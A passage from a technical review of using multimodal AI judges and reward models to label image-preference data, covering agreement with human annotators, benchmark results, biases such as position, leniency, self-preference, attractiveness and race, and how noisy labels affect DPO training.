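Extra synthetic data may also stop helping at a different point for images than for text. Every synthetic text pair came from one small model and one judge, and the researchers suspect that this limited how much new information each additional pair could add. Syn-Pic used four generators and five scorers, which may provide more variety.

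The study's human and synthetic datasets contained different answers as well as different labels, so the study is not a comparison of labellers alone. Pick-a-Pic v2 and Syn-Pic have a similar problem because they contain different images.

The study does show that some human data is not worth buying at any price. One of its human datasets was built by inferring preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which reflect visibility and humour as well as helpfulness. All three models trained on it were worse after training than before.

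## How often model labels agree with people

The usual measure of an automatic labeller is its agreement rate with people, the share of pairs on which both choose the same image. Choosing at random would give 50%. No labeller can reach 100%, because people disagree too. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators of ImageRewardDB chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs, and that two of the researchers did so in 71.2%. Wu and colleagues, who built VisionPrefer, cite a human agreement rate of 78.1% for HPD.

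Researchers had GPT-4 Vision label pairs from ImageRewardDB and HPD, and it matched the human choices on close to 70% of pairs or slightly more. They concluded that it is about as reliable as a qualified annotator, because human agreement is also around 70%. This holds for ImageRewardDB, where GPT-4 Vision matched the human choices about five points more often than annotators matched each other, but not for HPD, where it fell about eight points short of the human rate.

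The HPD comparison may also mix two datasets. Wu and colleagues cite the first version of HPD as their test data, with labels from users of the chat service Discord, but they credit the human rate to the paper on HPD v2, whose labels came from hired annotators.

### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate is not the share of labels that are correct, because the person may be the one who is wrong. Suppose that one image in each pair really is better and that a person picks it 85% of the time. If people's errors are independent, two people agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

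$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

So they agree on 74.5% of pairs. Now suppose a model is right on a share $m$ of pairs and agrees with a person on 70%:

$$0.85m + 0.15(1 - m) = 0.70$$

This gives $m = 0.786$, so the model is right on about 79% of pairs. It is less accurate than the person, but the gap is smaller than the 30% disagreement might suggest.

The same calculation works for the two datasets, taking GPT-4 Vision's agreement rate as exactly 70% on both:

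| | ImageRewardDB | HPD |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| Implied accuracy of one person | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Vision agrees with a person | 70% | 70% |
| Implied accuracy of GPT-4 Vision | 86% | 77% |

A 70% agreement rate implies that a labeller is better than a single annotator on ImageRewardDB but worse than one on HPD. Even a perfect labeller would match a single ImageRewardDB annotator only 78% of the time.

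These estimates depend heavily on the errors being independent. In 100 pairs, the person from the first example makes 15 mistakes. Suppose the model makes $x$ of the same mistakes. Those pairs count as agreement, so only $70 - x$ of the 70 agreements are correct. The model is also right on the $15 - x$ pairs that only the person gets wrong, so it labels $85 - 2x$ pairs correctly in total.

| Mistakes shared with the person | Model's accuracy |
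|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| about 3 (independent errors) | 79% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 15 | 55% |

The agreement rate is 70% in every row. In practice, people and models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, both may overlook a sixth finger or choose the more colourful image at first glance. A reward model trained on people's choices may also have learned their mistakes.

People make some of the same mistakes too, so the human agreement rate doesn't establish how accurate people are either. For example, two people who are each right on only 75% of pairs would still agree on 74.5% of them if about half of their mistakes were the same.

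### How well VP-Score predicts human choices

VP-Score, the reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on GPT-4 Vision's ratings, provides another test of those labels. It learned from no human preference pairs, so its accuracy on human choices shows how much of people's taste the model labels contain. Here are its results alongside three reward models trained on human labels and an aesthetic scorer that doesn't see the prompt, all in percent:

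| Model | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP-Score | 66.3 | 79.4 | 67.1 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| Aesthetic scorer | 57.4 | 76.8 | 56.8 |

HPS v2 has a clear lead over VP-Score only on HPD v2, the dataset it was trained on. PickScore likewise does best on Pick-a-Pic. On the other two test sets, VP-Score and HPS v2 are nearly equal. The ImageRewardDB test set has 6,399 comparisons, so VP-Score's 0.6-point lead there is fewer than 40 pairs. On these older images, a reward model trained on model labels predicted people's preferences about as well as those trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices.

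The aesthetic scorer correctly predicts 76.8% of the choices in HPD v2 from looks alone. VP-Score's 79.4% on that dataset is therefore less impressive than it seems, and may reflect less skill than its 66.3% on ImageRewardDB.

### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked

The same judge can agree with people more often on some sets of pairs than on others. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 70.8% of text-to-image pairs from the Multimodal RewardBench 2 benchmark, but on only 65.6% of pairs from HPSv3's data. Within the benchmark, the rate ranged from 65.0% to 78.5% depending on the source of the prompts.

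Leaving out ties can also raise a study's agreement rate. *Generation Navigator* (2026) found that a multimodal judge agreed with people on about 70.3% of comparisons, counting only those without a tie. If people called 30 of 100 pairs ties and the judge matched them on 49 of the other 70, the published rate would be 70%. But a developer labelling new pairs doesn't know which ones people would call ties, so those 30 would also get labels, which wouldn't reflect any human preference. Discarding close calls partly solves this problem. The judge in *Generation Navigator* declares a tie when its two scores differ by less than 0.3.

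Ties in the judge's own ratings also affect measured agreement. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports two accuracy figures for Qwen3-VL-8B when it rated the benchmark's images one at a time, 26.5% and 58.0%. Most likely, many images received equal ratings and the lower figure counts every tie as an error.

Filtering the human labels has a large effect on agreement too. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three experts relabel GenAI-Bench and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 73.9% to 84.8%, and the scores of all the other judges tested rose by 4 to 11 points. Some of the discarded pairs had wrong labels or mismatched images, so part of the increase is a fair correction. The rest comes from dropping pairs on which people disagree. Xu and colleagues' test set is also selective, with prompts only from annotators who agreed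 more often with the researchers.

Majority votes raise the rate as well. If three people are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right on 94% of pairs. The model with 79% accuracy would agree with that majority on 75% of pairs instead of 70%, with no change to the model. Xu and colleagues' figures show a similar increase. Researchers matched individual annotators on 65.3% of pairs, but matched the annotators' majority choice on 73.4%. (Oddly, individual annotators matched the majority on only 53.9%, which is hard to reconcile with how often they matched each other.)

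Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because every judge gets the same pairs and the same rules.

### Which qualities models judge well

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) looked at separate qualities rather than only an overall choice. They generated pairs of images with 14 open models. More than 40 AI researchers compared the pairs, with one researcher per pair giving seven ratings on a five-step scale. Multimodal language models then answered the same questions.

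The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and also calculated the correlation between the ratings. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best of the multimodal models:

| Quality | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Requested objects are present | 0.229 | 0.501 |
| Anatomy | 0.152 | 0.398 |
| Composition (objects are in the right places) | 0.147 | 0.467 |
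| Aesthetics | 0.127 | 0.376 |
| Artifacts | 0.117 | 0.349 |
| Style | 0.110 | 0.337 |
| Overall | 0.176 | 0.461 |

GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present, and least on style, artifacts and aesthetics. On the overall rating, PickScore's kappa (0.164) was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, but its correlation (0.498) was higher.

Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the models align well with people overall, but their data gives reason to doubt this. They also had college students rate some of the pairs. Agreement between the students and the researchers had kappas of 0.34 to 0.70 and correlations of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the quality being rated. Every GPT-4o figure is below those ranges. The low kappas may be partly due to the five-step scale, on which "slightly better" and "much better" are different answers but give the same preference label.

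People and models also seem to weigh these qualities differently. The researchers' overall ratings were strongly correlated with every quality except the presence of the requested objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings depended much more on whether those objects were present. In a pair like the two boats, a person might choose the more attractive image and Claude the one that matches the prompt.

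The second part of the study used simpler images with known answers. For anatomy, the researchers rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with abnormal joints. For composition, they placed two household objects above, below or beside each other. For style, a model had to classify each image as matching the named style or not. For aesthetics, it had to rate each image from 1 to 10.

| Task | Human evaluator | Best multimodal model | Model trained for the task |
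|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy (accuracy) | 78.2% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Composition (accuracy) | 99% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Style (accuracy) | 79% | 62.7% | 81.8% |
| Aesthetics (correlation) | 0.671 | 0.586 | 0.847 |

None of the general models did meaningfully better than chance on anatomy. They often labelled dynamic but possible poses, such as a person kicking a football, as distorted. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their accuracy was still only 46% to 54%. Training improved results on composition and style much more than on anatomy.

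The "correct" aesthetics ratings came from another model, AesExpert. The trained model predicted those ratings better than the human evaluator did, but that doesn't mean it judges aesthetics better.

All the general models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *MJ-Bench* (Chen et al.) found that small scoring models gave better feedback than open multimodal models on image quality and match to the prompt, but worse feedback on safety and bias.

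### Current judges

The main recent test of these judges is the benchmark by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs from recent generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Three professional annotators compared each pair, and their majority vote set the label. Every judge saw each pair twice, with the order of the images reversed, and both answers counted towards its score. The table gives the top five judges' agreement with people, in percent:

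| Judge | Same generator | Different generators | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 73.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6 | 71.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 | 64.1 |

Images from the same generator tend to differ less, which makes them harder to compare. A developer who labels such pairs should expect results closer to the same-generator figures. GPT-4o, which labelled or filtered several of the datasets in earlier sections, reached only 60.3% overall. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4%, about the same as random guessing.

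Hu and colleagues report that people agreed with each other on 95.3% of these pairs, a rate far above even Gemini 3 Pro's, but the selection of pairs exaggerates the gap. The researchers first removed pairs that were easy for nine multimodal models, then removed pairs on which people disagreed or had no clear preference, which left about half of the pairs that people had judged. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), reviewers at the annotation company also looked into disagreements and corrected judgements where necessary, which would raise the human rate too. On unfiltered pairs, people would agree less often, and more of the pairs would probably be easy for the models.

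Later studies have tested newer judges. Kan and colleagues compared them on this benchmark and on GenAI-Bench, an older one from 2024, after removing ties:

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7 | 66.2 |
| RubricRM-9B | 72.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.9 |
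| PickScore | 57.6 | 70.0 |
| HPS v2 | 55.0 | 68.8 |

The three older reward models beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GenAI-Bench but fall well behind them on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on images from early generators do worse on images from recent ones. PickScore may therefore still be a reasonable labeller for images like those it was trained on, but it is a poor choice for images from current generators.

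Small differences in these scores mean little, because with 1,000 pairs chance alone typically moves a score by more than a point. The instructions given to a judge also affect its score. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, scored 62.0% in Hu and colleagues' test and 66.6% in Kan and colleagues'. Kan and colleagues report 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same score Hu and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models' image-editing scores are also identical, so Kan and colleagues may have reused the older results.

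*Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* (2026), a leaderboard on the site Wizwand, lists 75.1% agreement with human preferences for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and 78.9% with a method called ARR. The second figure was the highest on the list as of May 2026. ARR is probably Auto-Rubric as Reward, in which a model writes yes-or-no criteria for each prompt before choosing an image. GPT-5's agreement rose by a similar amount with ARR, from 70.5% to 74.7%.

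RubricRM-9B is much smaller but comes close to these scores. It writes weighted criteria for the prompt, rates both images from 0 to 4 on each, and chooses the image with the higher weighted total. Kan and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 pairs with human labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example criteria and ratings after receiving the human label, so it didn't decide which image was better. Training raised the underlying model's score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 66.9% to 72.0%. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge outperforms Gemini 2.5 Flash and approaches GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

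Hu and colleagues also tested whether closer agreement with people leads to better images. They generated eight images per prompt and had different judges pick the best one. In general, judges that agreed with people more often picked images that scored higher on a separate benchmark. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79%.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helped much less. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine answers for each pair. Averaged over text-to-image generation and three other tasks, this improved the GPT and Gemini models they tested by only about one percentage point and didn't improve the Qwen3-VL models. A majority vote would cancel many errors that varied randomly between answers, so most of these judges' errors must recur each time they see the same pair.

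## Systematic biases in model labels

Two equally accurate labellers can produce data of very different value. Suppose each chooses the better image in 80% of 1,000 pairs, and the more saturated image in each pair is better exactly half the time.

The first labeller's 200 mistakes are random. It picks the saturated image in 400 of the 500 pairs where that image is better and in 100 of the 500 where it is worse, or 500 pairs in total. The second labeller's 200 mistakes all occur in pairs where the muted image is better, so it picks the saturated image in 700 pairs. Its labels contain a preference for saturation unrelated to quality, and DPO trains the generator on that preference too.

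Two labellers can be equally accurate even if one makes random mistakes and the other picks the more saturated image 70% of the time. Collecting ten times as many pairs helps with the first labeller, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the second would still favour saturated images at the same rate. Since comparing their accuracy can't reveal this bias, researchers instead change one thing about an image or its presentation and check whether the labeller's answer changes.

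### Image order

A multimodal language model that compares two candidates may favour the one shown first or the one shown second. Showing each pair in both orders tests for this bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested five models this way on text answers about images, and the consistency of their choices varied widely. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared generated images in both orders and averaged the results, which controls for the bias but doesn't show how large it was.

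A developer can measure a judge's position bias by swapping the order of the images in a few hundred pairs and counting how often its choice changes. The check needs repeating when the provider updates the model. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions a re-test of GPT-4 Vision that found a significant drop in its performance as a judge.

Swapping the image order also remedies position bias. Suppose a judge picks the better image in 70 of 100 pairs regardless of order, and whichever image comes first in the other 30. Asking once per pair in random order gives about 85 right labels and 15 wrong ones. Asking in both orders reveals the 30 pairs with contradictory answers. Dropping them leaves 70 correct labels, but the second round of questions doubles the labelling cost.

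Randomising the image order needs no extra requests, and it at least stops position bias from favouring any kind of image. A fixed order is much worse, because if a program always lists Stable Diffusion XL's image before Stable Diffusion 1.5's, a preference for the first position becomes a preference for one generator. VisionPrefer's requests contained four images each, so putting every image in every position once would take four requests. Reward models avoid the problem because they score each image separately.

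### Ratings clustered at the top

In VisionPrefer, GPT-4 Vision spread its prompt-following ratings almost evenly from 1 to 5 but gave most images a 5 for fidelity and harmlessness, so few pairs differ on those two aspects. If ratings are independent, at least 64% of pairs tie when 80% of images get a 5, compared with 20% when ratings are spread evenly.

When a developer averages the aspect scores and two images tie on fidelity and harmlessness, prompt-following and aesthetics determine which one is preferred. An image with a deformed hand can then win because of its colours.

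Wu and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that most of the images were undistorted and harmless. This is plausible for harmlessness, since they had filtered out unsafe prompts. It is less plausible for fidelity, because they also describe deformed hands and limbs as a common problem with diffusion models, and about half of their images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Parthasarathy and colleagues' finding that newer models could barely detect abnormal joints also suggests that GPT-4 Vision missed defects. Having people rate a sample of the images it scored 5 would show whether it did.

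Some judges are also far more lenient than others. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave 100 generated images of people an average score of 1.14, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave the same images an average of 3.57. It would therefore be a mistake to compare two images using scores from different judges.

One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the language model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives one image a 5 with 90% probability and a 4 with 10%, and another image a 5 with 60% and a 4 with 40%. Both images would normally receive a 5, but their weighted ratings are 4.9 and 4.6. Koyama, Wada and colleagues note in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) that caption scores that use such probabilities tend to match human judgements more closely. The method works only with models whose providers make the probabilities available.

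### Reliance on text over the image

A judge with access to an image may still base its decision on the text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of text answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs when it had the image and 65.5% when it didn't. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the image never raised agreement by more than about four percentage points.

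The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. When people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other contained a mistake, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower than when they preferred the more informative one. Combined with its overall accuracy, this implies accuracies of about 26% and 85%. Making the answers equally long reduced the gap only to 45 points, so length was not the main cause.

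Zou and colleagues found that the judges could often answer the original question correctly but still chose the wrong answer when comparing two. Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image and then compare each with the corrected version. It reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised performance by up to 9.8%.

These numbers don't apply to preference pairs for image generators, because the candidates are images and a judge can't favour the longer answer. But a judge comparing images may well also fail to use everything it can recognise, which is a reason to ask it about each requirement of a prompt before asking which image is better.

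Lee and colleagues also tested text answers, with a broader set of changes. They assembled 1,804 samples, had 26 multimodal models score answers from 1 to 10, and altered the question, the image or the answer in nine ways. Some changes, such as removing the image, should lower the score because the judge can no longer confirm the answer. The researchers measured each drop as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 50%, because the lowest score is 1.

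| Judge | Image replaced by a black one | Image replaced by an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (with reasoning) | 29% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Average of all judges | 29% | 52% |

Most judges kept giving high scores to answers they couldn't check. Allowing them to decline to score an answer did not solve this. Three judges given that option declined on 7% to 26% of the samples, and overall reliability on the rest was slightly lower than before. Instructions to inspect the question, image and answer separately helped more, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's overall reliability score from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645.

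The black-image test is relevant to labelling in practice because some image generators return a black picture when their safety filter rejects the result. The test does not show whether judges also overrate such pictures as candidates, but a program can easily remove them before labelling.

Training a judge on too much text may contribute to the problem. Ko and colleagues trained judges on written evaluations alone and got good results from about 1,000 examples. With more examples, the judges improved on text but got worse on two image-related benchmarks, including MJ-Bench, which tests judges of generated images.

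### Words, boxes and brightness in generated images

The most direct evidence about generated images comes from Hwang and colleagues. They had DALL·E 3 draw 500 images, often from prompts they had deliberately altered, so that the images matched the original prompts to varying degrees. Eight judges scored the match before and after the researchers made changes that should not affect it. These are some of the average scores for indoor scenes, which were among the most affected:

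| Judge | Original | Brighter | Black border | Prompt written on image | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.30 | 1.42 |

Writing the prompt on the image raised the average score for every judge and scene type. The other changes were less consistent. For GPT-4o, about two thirds of the combinations of change and scene type raised the average.

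The effects also appeared in direct comparisons. For four of the five scene types, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred one set of images to a second set made from the same prompts only after the researchers altered the first set.

Generators rarely write the prompt across a picture or draw boxes around objects, so most ordinary pairs won't trigger the largest effects. Brightness varies naturally, but brightening never raised GPT-4.1's average by more than 0.08 points. An effect of that size would mostly change the labels of close pairs.

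Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes only reduced the average increase from a black border from 10.4% to 10.1%. Having it reason step by step reduced the increase to 7.4%, but made the effect of boxes worse. Screening the images is likely to work better. Text-recognition software can flag images that contain words from the prompt, and a simple program can find and crop black borders.

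### Preference for particular models

Koyama and colleagues tested whether models favour their own output. Twelve multimodal models each captioned 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human reference captions and once without, for a total of nearly 1.3 million scores.

A model may rate its own captions highly because they are good, or because it rates everything highly. The researchers therefore adjusted the averages, first putting all the judges on the same scale to remove differences in leniency, then comparing the twelve judges' scores for each model's captions to remove differences in caption quality. If a model has no preference for itself, the adjusted average it gives its own captions should be near zero.

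All twelve models scored above zero for self-preference. InternVL2.5-8B scored highest when the judges used reference captions, at 3.02, which is close to the maximum possible with twelve judges. It rated its own captions far higher than the other judges did, but the adjusted score doesn't show the difference in ordinary points. Some models also favoured captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured those from other LLaVA models, perhaps because they share components and training data.

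The remedy is to combine several judges. Koyama and colleagues' version, Pomms, selects a set of models and fits a weight to each one's scores. It reduced the bias without losing performance.

These are again judgements of text. The effect probably arises because a language model assigns high probability to its own wording, and a judge that did not help make the images has no such connection to them. The result is more relevant when one model both generates and judges the images, as Janus-Pro-7B does in *OSPO*, or when the judge and the generator share components. Testing this would require the same design with images in place of captions. Until then, a developer can reduce the risk by using judges unrelated to the generators.

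A preference for one generator can also be legitimate. GPT-4 Vision usually chose images from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 over those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but Wu and colleagues point out that people did too.

### Strong guidance, vivid colours and attractive faces

Both people and models also prefer images generated with strong guidance, as Wu and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion XL showed. This preference is partly justified because these images usually follow their prompts more closely, but the labels become misleading if the judge also prefers harsh colours.

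A better way to test a judge for bias is to show it pairs of images made with different guidance scales, where both images meet every requirement of the prompt. If the judge still favours the higher scale, something other than prompt-following must explain its preference. This test can reveal a bias that people share, whereas comparing the judge's choices with people's can't. The simplest remedy is to use the same scale for both images in a pair, though this reduces variety.

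The same approach works for saturation. A program can measure the colours in both images of each pair and count how often the labels favour the more vivid one. Averaging the rankings of scorers with opposing biases, such as PickScore and HPS v2, can partly cancel those biases, but it can't remove one that all the scorers share.

Reward models seem to share a bias towards attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used an editing model to change 40 attributes, from hair colour to attractiveness, one at a time in 100 photographs of faces, producing 16,000 images. They had reward models score each image for the prompt "a photo of a face", which doesn't mention beauty.

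Scores from all five reward models trained on human preferences rose with the strength of the attractiveness edit. The correlation was 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. For every model except ImageReward, this was the strongest of the 40 correlations. The edits may not isolate attractiveness perfectly, because it overlaps with youth, and PickScore's scores also rose with edits that made faces look younger (0.56).

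Multimodal language models show less sign of this. When Hwang and colleagues applied a beauty filter to generated images of people, four judges gave higher scores on average and four gave lower ones. They asked the judges only how well the images matched their prompts, so a question about aesthetics might produce a different result.

### Race, gender and culture

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested reward models with sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. A neutral measure of quality should give the images in a set similar scores, but each model consistently favoured some groups:

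- HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest.
- CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last.
- VQAScore ranked images of White people above those of Black people when the prompt was positive, and the other way round when it was negative.

For prompts about occupations, the scores also correlated with the share of women in each job according to US employment statistics. An image of a woman therefore tends to score higher when the prompt names a job in which most workers are women.

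VQAScore is biased even though it never learned from human preference labels, so those labels are not the only source of bias. Shared bias also limits the benefit of combining scorers. Syn-Pic's five scorers included versions of HPS, ImageReward and VQAScore. These three may all favour White people for many prompts, and adding up the scorers' votes would then preserve the preference.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then adjusted the starting noise of images to raise their scores, without training the generator. After they raised HPS or ImageReward scores, a classifier labelled the subject as White in more than 80% of the images that had originally shown Black people, although the prompts didn't mention race. With PickScore, the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

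*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) measured gender and ethnic preferences in two versions of HPS v2, in PickScore, and in CLIP, the model the others started from. Including CLIP helps show which preferences a reward model inherited and which it learned from human choices. The study also reports such biases in the human preference datasets.

Both studies tested scoring models, so their results don't establish how GPT-4o or Gemini would label the same images. MJ-Bench found that open multimodal models gave better feedback on bias than small scoring models did, which is some reason to expect a difference. A developer can check any labeller by generating pairs that differ only in the person shown and counting how often it prefers each group. Excluding pairs in which race or gender differs when the prompt doesn't call for it would stop the labeller from choosing on that basis.

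Cultural bias is harder to test because a culture has no single correct depiction. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the problem as judging whether an image's details, such as those of a festival, are plausible for the prompt. It proposes a reward model designed to detect such details and evaluates it country by country, while acknowledging that a country is only a rough stand-in for a culture. Tests that vary only race and gender can't measure this bias, because a labeller could treat all groups equally and still prefer a Western-style wedding for a prompt that calls for a Nigerian one.

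### Biases in human labels

Human labels have many of the same problems. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces, supposedly all generated by AI. Half were real photographs, so the researchers could compare two real faces and largely rule out differences in image quality. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only fidelity or quality.

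The researchers also compared real faces with generated ones. When the generated faces were much more attractive, they led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were slightly more attractive, they led by 12 points, or about 52%. The more attractive group scored higher both times, but the two leads aren't directly comparable because the differences in attractiveness were not the same size.

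The bias was stronger when participants were instructed to rank by aesthetic preference than when they were instructed to rank by fidelity (p = 0.028). This fits the results for reward models. Pick-a-Pic asked users to click the image they personally preferred, while ImageRewardDB's instructions emphasised prompt-following, fidelity and harmlessness. ImageReward showed the weakest preference for attractive faces. With so few datasets, the instructions may not be the only explanation.

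Labels also depend on who the annotators are. The first version of HPD relied on Discord users, and Pick-a-Pic on people who chose to try an image generator online. In HPD v2, one person ranked each set of training images, so each of the 50 labellers determined about 12,900 choices if they shared the work equally. Using several annotators per pair reduces the influence of any one person, but not that of a taste the whole group shares. Limiting the effect of a shared taste requires recruiting from different groups and recording who made each choice, so that developers can compare the groups' choices.

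Prompts can bias even careful annotators. An annotator who follows DiffusionDB's many ArtStation prompts will often reward the polished look of digital art. A reward model may then learn to prefer that look even when a prompt doesn't ask for it. Wu and colleagues found that rewriting the prompts with GPT-4 greatly reduced the number of style words and contradictory prompts, although they also used GPT-4 to identify the contradictions. The same rewriting would help human annotators if it keeps the content of the original prompt.

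## Training on wrong labels and correcting for them

The DPO loss turns the generator's denoising errors on a pair into a probability $p$ that image A is the preferred one. A label for A pushes $p$ up with a strength of $1 - p$, and a label for B pushes it down with a strength of $p$. At the start of training $p$ is 0.5, so one wrong label cancels one right label. Later, a wrong label has more effect than a right one. Once $p$ has reached 0.9, a right label for A pushes with a strength of 0.1 and a wrong label for B with a strength of 0.9.

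Suppose people unanimously prefer A in pairs of a certain kind, but a random 20% of the labels name B. The pushes balance when

$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2\,p$$

which gives $p = 0.8$. With clean labels, $p$ would keep rising towards 1. The flips make the generator less confident, but it still learns to favour A. If only 70% of people prefer A, the same flips lower the best-fitting probability from 0.7 to 0.62. In both cases the distance from 0.5 shrinks by 40%, and the direction would reverse only if more than half of the labels were wrong.

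Systematic labelling errors can reverse the preference the generator learns. Suppose a labeller picks the wrong image in 70% of the pairs where the better image has muted colours. For those pairs, the best-fitting probability that the better image is preferred is 0.3, so DPO trains the generator towards the vivid one. The labeller's overall accuracy can still look respectable. If these pairs make up a fifth of the data and the labeller is right on 90% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 78%.

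This arithmetic describes the generator's implied predictions, not its images. DPO can lower its loss even as the generator gets worse at denoising both images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the push away from the rejected image so that, to a first approximation, the error on the preferred image never rises. If the label is wrong, this limit keeps the error from rising on the worse image instead.

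### Random flips in practice

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, flipped part of Pick-a-Pic v2's human labels at random and trained two generators on the result with ordinary DPO. These are the ImageReward scores:

| Labels flipped | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
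| 30% | −0.05 | 0.66 |

Flipping 20% of the labels removed about half of the gain from DPO on both models. That is close to the 40% loss of confidence in the calculation above, although ImageReward and the implied probability are on different scales. Even with 30% of the labels flipped, both models scored higher than before tuning.

Noisy labels are also a poor substitute for fewer clean ones. On close pairs, if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, it takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many to show the direction of a preference equally well, which is 2.8 times as many with 20% flips and 25 times as many with 40%. Similarly, *DenseDPO* (2025), which tunes video generators, reports that training on half of the labels worked clearly better than training on all of them with 40% flipped.

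### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Real labellers make errors that follow patterns, and finding those patterns requires some human labels. Debiased DPO (DeDPO), which Pham and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the model labels on a larger set.

Pham and colleagues ran their main experiment on FiFA-5K, a set of 5,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) selected these pairs in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Pham and colleagues kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B label the other 3,750. On a held-out subset, Qwen's labels matched the human labels on about 80% of pairs, and CLIP's matched on about 50%.

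The 80% is surprisingly high, given that the same Qwen model scored only 50.4% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. FiFA favours pairs with a large gap in PickScore, whereas the benchmark excludes pairs that were easy for models. Qwen would probably match people's choices less often on an unfiltered set.

To write the loss, let $z$ be 1 if people prefer image A and 0 if they prefer B, and let $g$ be the model's label on the same scale. The DPO loss for one pair is then

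$$\ell(p, z) = -z \log p - (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

(The paper's version has a plus sign before the second term, apparently by mistake.) With $n_l$ human-labelled pairs and $n_u$ others, the DeDPO loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n_l+n_u}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(p, g) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\ell(p, z) - \ell(p, g)\big]$$

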